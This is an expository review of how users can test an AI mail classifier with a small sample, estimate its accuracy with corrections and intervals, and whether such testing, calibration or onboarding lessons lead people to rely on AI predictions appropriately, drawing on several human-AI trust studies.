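Participants in the 2011 trial approved about one wrong label for every three they caught, which suggests that users catch about 75% of wrong labels (r = 0.75). Suppose they also accept 95% of correct labels (a = 0.95). If the classifier's true accuracy is 85%, a user would accept 84.5% of its labels, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. For the least certain messages, where true accuracy is 40%, the user would accept 53%. For a folder with 98% accuracy, the user would accept about 94%. A user who makes these mistakes can therefore estimate overall accuracy about right but underestimate the difference between reliable and unreliable inputs.

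If p is the share of labels accepted, the corrected accuracy is (p + r − 1)/(a + r − 1). For the least certain messages, this is (0.53 − 0.25)/0.70, or 40%. But the user needs to know a and r. Lee and colleagues estimate these by comparing the AI judge with people, whom they treat as correct. A user with private categories has nobody to compare with. Judging some messages again a week later would reveal inconsistency, but not repeated mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero.

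Rereading a few messages is more practical than correcting the total. Rejections in the random tests are worth rereading because, when each test counts as nine messages, one careless rejection adds nine nonexistent errors. Rejections of confident labels are also worth rereading. Berrada and colleagues traced their method's worst result to a collection of film reviews with wrong labels in its answer key. They found that the key was wrong for 75% of the 45 reviews on which the tested model's answer differed most sharply from it.

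Some messages, such as a question about insuring both a car and a motorcycle, have no single right label. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. A user can write down such a rule, for example that all insurance belongs under cars, ideally before seeing the assistant's label. If no rule fits, the user can count the message as unclear and report a range. With 16 right labels, two wrong and two unclear, the share of right labels in the sample is between 80% and 90%. Leaving out the unclear messages would give 16/18, or 89%, but that figure describes only messages with a clear answer.

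### A plan for 40 tests

The following procedure is inferred from these calculations, and no study has tested it with users. It assumes 200 messages and a program that can sort them by confidence.

1. Write down rules for borderline messages and decide how many errors would be acceptable. If the program learns from corrections, wait until the end to make them, so that all the tests apply to the same classifier.
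2. Judge the ten messages with the lowest confidence. These should reveal failures quickly and may suggest a pattern.
3. Judge 20 of the other 190 messages, using a random number generator to choose them. Picking "at random" by eye tends to favour messages that stand out.
4. Estimate the total number of errors. Multiply the share of failures in the random tests by 190, then add the failures from step 2.
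5. Choose the suspected pattern that would matter most if it were real. Draw ten new messages that fit it, again at random, and judge them. Leave these results out of the estimate in step 4.

Suppose seven of the ten least certain labels are wrong, as are two of the 20 random ones. The estimate is 7 + 19 = 26 errors, or an accuracy of 87%, with a range of about 68% to 94%. Suppose also that the errors seem to involve insurance, so the owner tests ten new insurance messages. If six are mislabeled, the Wilson interval for the failure rate on such messages is 31% to 83%, which is a good reason to check them by hand. If all ten are labeled correctly instead, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, so the owner has not shown that insurance messages are safe to leave unchecked.

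If the program doesn't show confidence values, the owner can use the ten tests in step 2 on messages that seem unusual or hard to classify. The estimate works the same way, as long as the owner chooses those ten before drawing the random sample from the rest.

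## Whether testing leads people to rely on a classifier appropriately

After 40 tests, the mailbox owner may know that the assistant is right about 87% of the time and often wrong about insurance. This knowledge is useful only if it changes which labels the owner accepts. Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they infer it from what people say or do, and their conclusions depend a lot on which they record.

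### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a classifier, ask them to estimate how often it is right, or record which of its labels they accept. An estimate can be checked against the classifier's actual accuracy, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 has no correct value to compare it with. Measuring whether people rely on the classifier appropriately requires both the share of right labels they accept and the share of wrong labels they reject, because someone who accepts every label scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

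Suppose the owner decides which of the assistant's labels to accept for 200 messages before testing it, and for another 200 afterwards. The assistant mislabels 30 messages in each set.

| Measure | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (of 7) | 4 | 6 |
| Estimated accuracy (true figure 85%) | 70% | 85% |
| Right labels accepted (of 170) | 136 | 144 |
| Wrong labels rejected (of 30) | 14 | 6 |
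| Correct decisions (of 200) | 150 | 150 |

The owner now reports more trust in the classifier and estimates its accuracy exactly, but still makes 50 mistakes, the same number as before. The owner accepted more wrong labels as well as more right ones. Accepting every label would have led to only 30 mistakes.

The numbers are invented, but a real experiment had a similar result. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people a model's confidence in each prediction. This helped calibrate people's trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the model's help (as recounted in Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, 2025).

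Stated trust and estimated accuracy may also be less distinct than they seem. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions from a classifier that looks for skin cancer in photos. For each one, participants rated their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93).

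Some systems combine what people say and do into one score. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates its user's trust, giving about 85% of the weight to whether the user accepts its answers and 15% to the user's own ratings. The chatbot compares this score with an estimate of its own trustworthiness and responds if the gap is too large. But a single score can hide poor reliance. After testing, the mailbox owner accepts 84% of the labels from an assistant that is right 85% of the time, so the gap is almost zero despite the 50 mistakes. Ding and colleagues also found that the chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the user's task.

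### What studies of testing have measured

Kulesza, Groce and their colleagues argued that testing helps people decide when to rely on a classifier, but their user trial measured the failures people found and their opinions of the program. Shinsel and colleagues went a little further and asked all 48 participants to estimate the assistant's accuracy, but did not report the estimates.

Participants who could see eleven other people's judgements disagreed with them about four times per session. The study offers this as evidence that they did not trust blindly, but it concerns their trust in the other testers and doesn't show how careful they would be with the assistant's labels in everyday use.

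A direct study would need another stage in which participants, after choosing and judging their own tests, receive new messages and decide which labels to accept. A comparison group would make the same decisions without testing the classifier first.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an experiment that comes fairly close to examining whether testing a classifier leads people to rely on it appropriately. Eleven physicians and three medical students used a classifier that sorts recorded heartbeats into four types. One version of the screen highlighted the parts of the recording that most affected the label. Another showed the 50 most similar training examples and their labels. A third version added an editor that let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a heartbeat and see how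 the output changed. For example, a narrow beat is one sign of a particular irregularity, so stretching a beat with that label should move the output towards "normal".

Each version came with 12 heartbeats, of which the classifier had labelled eight correctly and four incorrectly.

| Version | Agreed with right labels | Agreed with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 64% | 73% |
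| Similar training examples | 70% | 48% |
| Similar examples and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the highlights, participants agreed with wrong labels more often than with right ones. Seeing similar examples made them more selective, but being able to run their own tests added nothing measurable. With only 14 participants and four wrong labels per version, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Everyone also used the editor last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

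The participants were experts on heartbeats, though not necessarily on machine learning. They edited the same heartbeat whose label they were judging, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who have tested a classifier make better decisions about new inputs.

### Telling people how reliable a classifier is

Other studies give people information about a classifier instead of letting them test it. The older ones suggested that experience matters more than what people are told. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that telling people a model's accuracy affected their trust, but that the effect faded quickly once they saw the model in use, according to *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021). According to Nizri and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2019) found that trust tended to rise over a session with a system that was at least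 70% accurate and to fall with a less accurate one, and Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that both stated and observed accuracy influenced trust more than confidence values did.

These results are encouraging for testing, because tests let people observe a model's accuracy. But the results mainly concern people's overall trust in a model. More recent experiments have looked at individual predictions and decisions.

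Ventura and colleagues varied what people learned before they used the skin-cancer classifier. One group saw no example predictions, and three saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a lot. Only this warning reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual predictions. People who had seen confident examples gave much the same ratings as those who had seen unconfident ones.

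Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. However, they were not dermatologists, and nobody told them which predictions were right. Most people can't tell from a photo whether a mole is cancerous, but a person sorting their own mail can see that a message is not about motorcycles. The result is therefore weaker evidence about mail classifiers than about classifiers whose users can't judge for themselves whether a prediction is right.

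Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from measures of the classifier's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But some of those measures, such as the accuracy of the predictions people saw, also differed between sets, so even someone who gave every prediction the same rating would have been further off with some sets than others. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

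Calibrating a classifier, which makes its confidence more accurate, may not help on its own. Nizri and colleagues asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 others how likely they were to approve a loan. Each person saw 20 predictions and learned the outcome after each one. Calibration reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from about nine percentage points to less than one for rain, and from about six to less than one for loans. It had no detectable effect on people's stated trust or on how closely their decisions followed the predictions.

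Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the displayed values using prospect theory, which describes how people tend to treat very likely events as less likely than they are, and very unlikely events as more likely. To compensate, the program displayed more extreme values, such as 90% when the calibrated value was about 80%. Decisions then followed the predictions more closely, but the trust people reported on a questionnaire still didn't change.

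In the rain experiment, people had no other information about the weather, so following a good forecast made sense. A user who follows a mail classifier more closely also accepts more of its mistakes, unless they can tell which labels are doubtful.

Explanations of uncertainty have had mixed results too. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to compare classifiers of handwritten digits. 96 people saw only accuracy figures, and 100 also saw a map of the whole dataset that marked the uncertain inputs and showed some of the images. People who saw the map gave higher ratings to the classifier with fewer uncertain inputs. But they were no more satisfied with the explanation, and trusted it no more, than people who saw only the figures.

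When asked what decided their ratings, 36 people named the number of inputs marked as uncertain, and 29 named the individual images and whether their markings made sense. The number alone is a poor guide, because an overconfident classifier would also mark few inputs as uncertain. Checking whether the marked images look difficult is closer to testing the classifier. The study measured only ratings, so it doesn't show which group would have made better use of the classifier.

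### From a failure to a better decision

Testing can improve a user's decisions without any of these aids, but only if the user notices that a label is wrong, works out what kind of input the classifier gets wrong, remembers it, and recognises that kind of input later. People can fail at any of these steps.

People can miss a classifier's mistakes even when they check its labels. Users of the 2011 program read and approved some wrong labels. People can also talk themselves into accepting a wrong label. When the physicians in the heartbeat experiment used the version with highlighted features, they often abandoned their own first assessment and looked for something in the recording that justified the classifier's mistake. Choosing a label before seeing the classifier's may help. Ventura and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people commit to their own judgement before they saw the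 AI's advice reduced over-reliance.

Finding the pattern in a set of failures is difficult. Mozannar and colleagues taught 50 people about a simulated program that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. The program was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Participants worked through nine examples, each from a different topic. After answering, they saw the correct answer, the program's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of that kind of passage. They then wrote down a lesson about when to use the program.

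Only 25 of the 50 wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of the topic. For example, someone might write that the program was good at questions about people when it was only good at questions about musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a group that saw examples chosen by a different method, without the contrasting examples or word lists, 14 of 50 wrote the right lessons. Someone testing a mail program would usually have less help than either group, and real classifiers seldom fail on every message about a topic.

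People also generalise unreliably from correct answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. People left their estimates unchanged for most randomly paired questions, which is often sensible because the questions have little in common.

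When people did generalise, they were sometimes badly wrong. After seeing a model correctly track which positions three football players had swapped, some became more confident that it could solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it could not. Vafa and colleagues also used a statistical model of these responses to predict what people would expect from eight language models. When mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4 matched those expectations worst, although it was the most capable of the eight. The differences were small, with scores of 0.379 to 0.392, and current models are much stronger. But someone testing a classifier could still make the same error by assuming that two similar-looking messages are equally easy for it.

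The study by Mozannar and colleagues gives little evidence about how well people remember what they learn, because participants answered the final questions straight after the teaching and could see their own written lessons while doing so. A person who tests a spam filter may not need the result for weeks, and the filter may have changed by then. Writing down the lesson and the date would easily solve the memory problem, but the user would still need to test again after the filter changes.

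Even people who had written the right lessons often didn't follow them. For each of the final 15 questions, participants could answer it themselves or hand it to the program without seeing the program's answer. Mozannar and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct one. Participants with accurate lessons averaged 62.8 overall and the others averaged 53.5, although people who wrote good lessons may just have been more careful.

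They did less well at deciding when to use the program. They averaged 73.9 on questions they answered themselves and 53.4 on those they handed over. The program was right on seven of the 15 questions, so they would have scored about 47 by handing over questions at random. If they had followed accurate lessons exactly, they would have scored close to 100.

A mail user also has to recognise the kind of message without reading it in full. Knowing that the assistant gets messages about insurance wrong helps if "insurance" is in the subject line, but knowing that it gets sarcastic messages wrong saves no time, because the user has to read every message to find the sarcastic ones.

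A program could recognise which lesson applies to each input and show it alongside. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried something similar in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, using a program that detects traffic lights in blurred road photos. Their software found ten kinds of photo for which people needed to change how they used the detector, and described each kind in words. Some participants studied an example of each kind and learned whether to use or ignore the detector for that kind. Others saw this advice next to the photos they had to judge, and some had both. Each group had 50 people, who judged 20 photos per version.

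| Help given | Correct answers | Pressed "Use AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lessons nor advice | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Lessons beforehand | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Advice beside the photos | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| Lessons and advice | 79.9% | 66.5% |

Only the lessons on their own produced a statistically significant improvement over no help. Adding the advice made people use the detector far more often but did not make their answers more accurate. Button use is an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone could follow the detector by entering its answer themselves.

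The software chose the examples and wrote the lessons, using labelled photos and records of how earlier participants had done. A user testing alone would have to do this work, and half the participants in the 2021 study couldn't do it even with help.

### Whether finding failures makes people distrust a good classifier

Testing could also make people rely on a classifier less than they should. A user who starts with the least certain labels may see mostly failures, and may remember them better than any corrected estimate of accuracy.

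There is some evidence that wrong answers affect people's beliefs more than right ones. Vafa and colleagues' statistical model predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations about another question after seeing a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. In one of their examples, a right answer to an easy question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

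These figures show how often beliefs would change but not by how much, and nobody in the survey had to act on their beliefs. Other results give less reason for concern. Participants in the study by Ventura and colleagues were no more sceptical after seeing unconfident predictions than after seeing confident ones, although an unconfident prediction is not necessarily wrong. In the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, participants' stated trust did not change significantly between the first and last of the 20 predictions, even though they saw which ones were wrong.

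The usual reply to the objection is that users should learn which kinds of input the classifier gets wrong, so that they can distrust it only on those. Suppose that, of the next 200 messages, the classifier mislabels 12 of the 20 about insurance and 18 of the other 180. A user who has lost all trust in it reads all 200 messages to find the 30 errors, while one who distrusts it only on insurance reads 20 and finds 12. Missing the other 18 may be acceptable for discussion-group messages, but not for medical or legal ones.

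Reliability can vary a lot by kind of input. The heartbeat classifier was right 98.3% of the time overall and 99.6% of the time on normal beats, but only about 70% of the time on two of the three irregular types. A doctor who saw several errors on those two types would have little reason to doubt a "normal" label, except that the classifier might have mislabelled some irregular beats as normal.

The traffic-light experiment supports this reply. Participants who learned where the detector was weak used it more often than those who had no lessons, and their accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The nine-point increase in use is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because it is only about twice its standard error. Everyone, including those who had no lessons, had read a summary of the detector's accuracy for different kinds of photo, such as 90% with more than five traffic lights and 62%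 with one to four, but knowing these figures was apparently not enough. The lessons added practice, feedback and a recommendation for each kind of photo.

The benefit did not appear in a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Participants were right 74.4% of the time with lessons and 75.0% without. Learning about the model's weaknesses did not change how often they used its answers. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons added little because the model was much better than people at the task, and because its explanations often already indicated uncertainty.

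The evidence for the reply therefore comes from people's decisions, though in only one of two tasks, while the evidence for undue distrust comes from changes in people's beliefs. But the lessons covered both the kinds of input where people should use the program and the kinds where they should ignore it. A list of the least certain labels shows mostly the program's weaknesses, and neither task tested how people rely on a classifier after seeing only its weaknesses.
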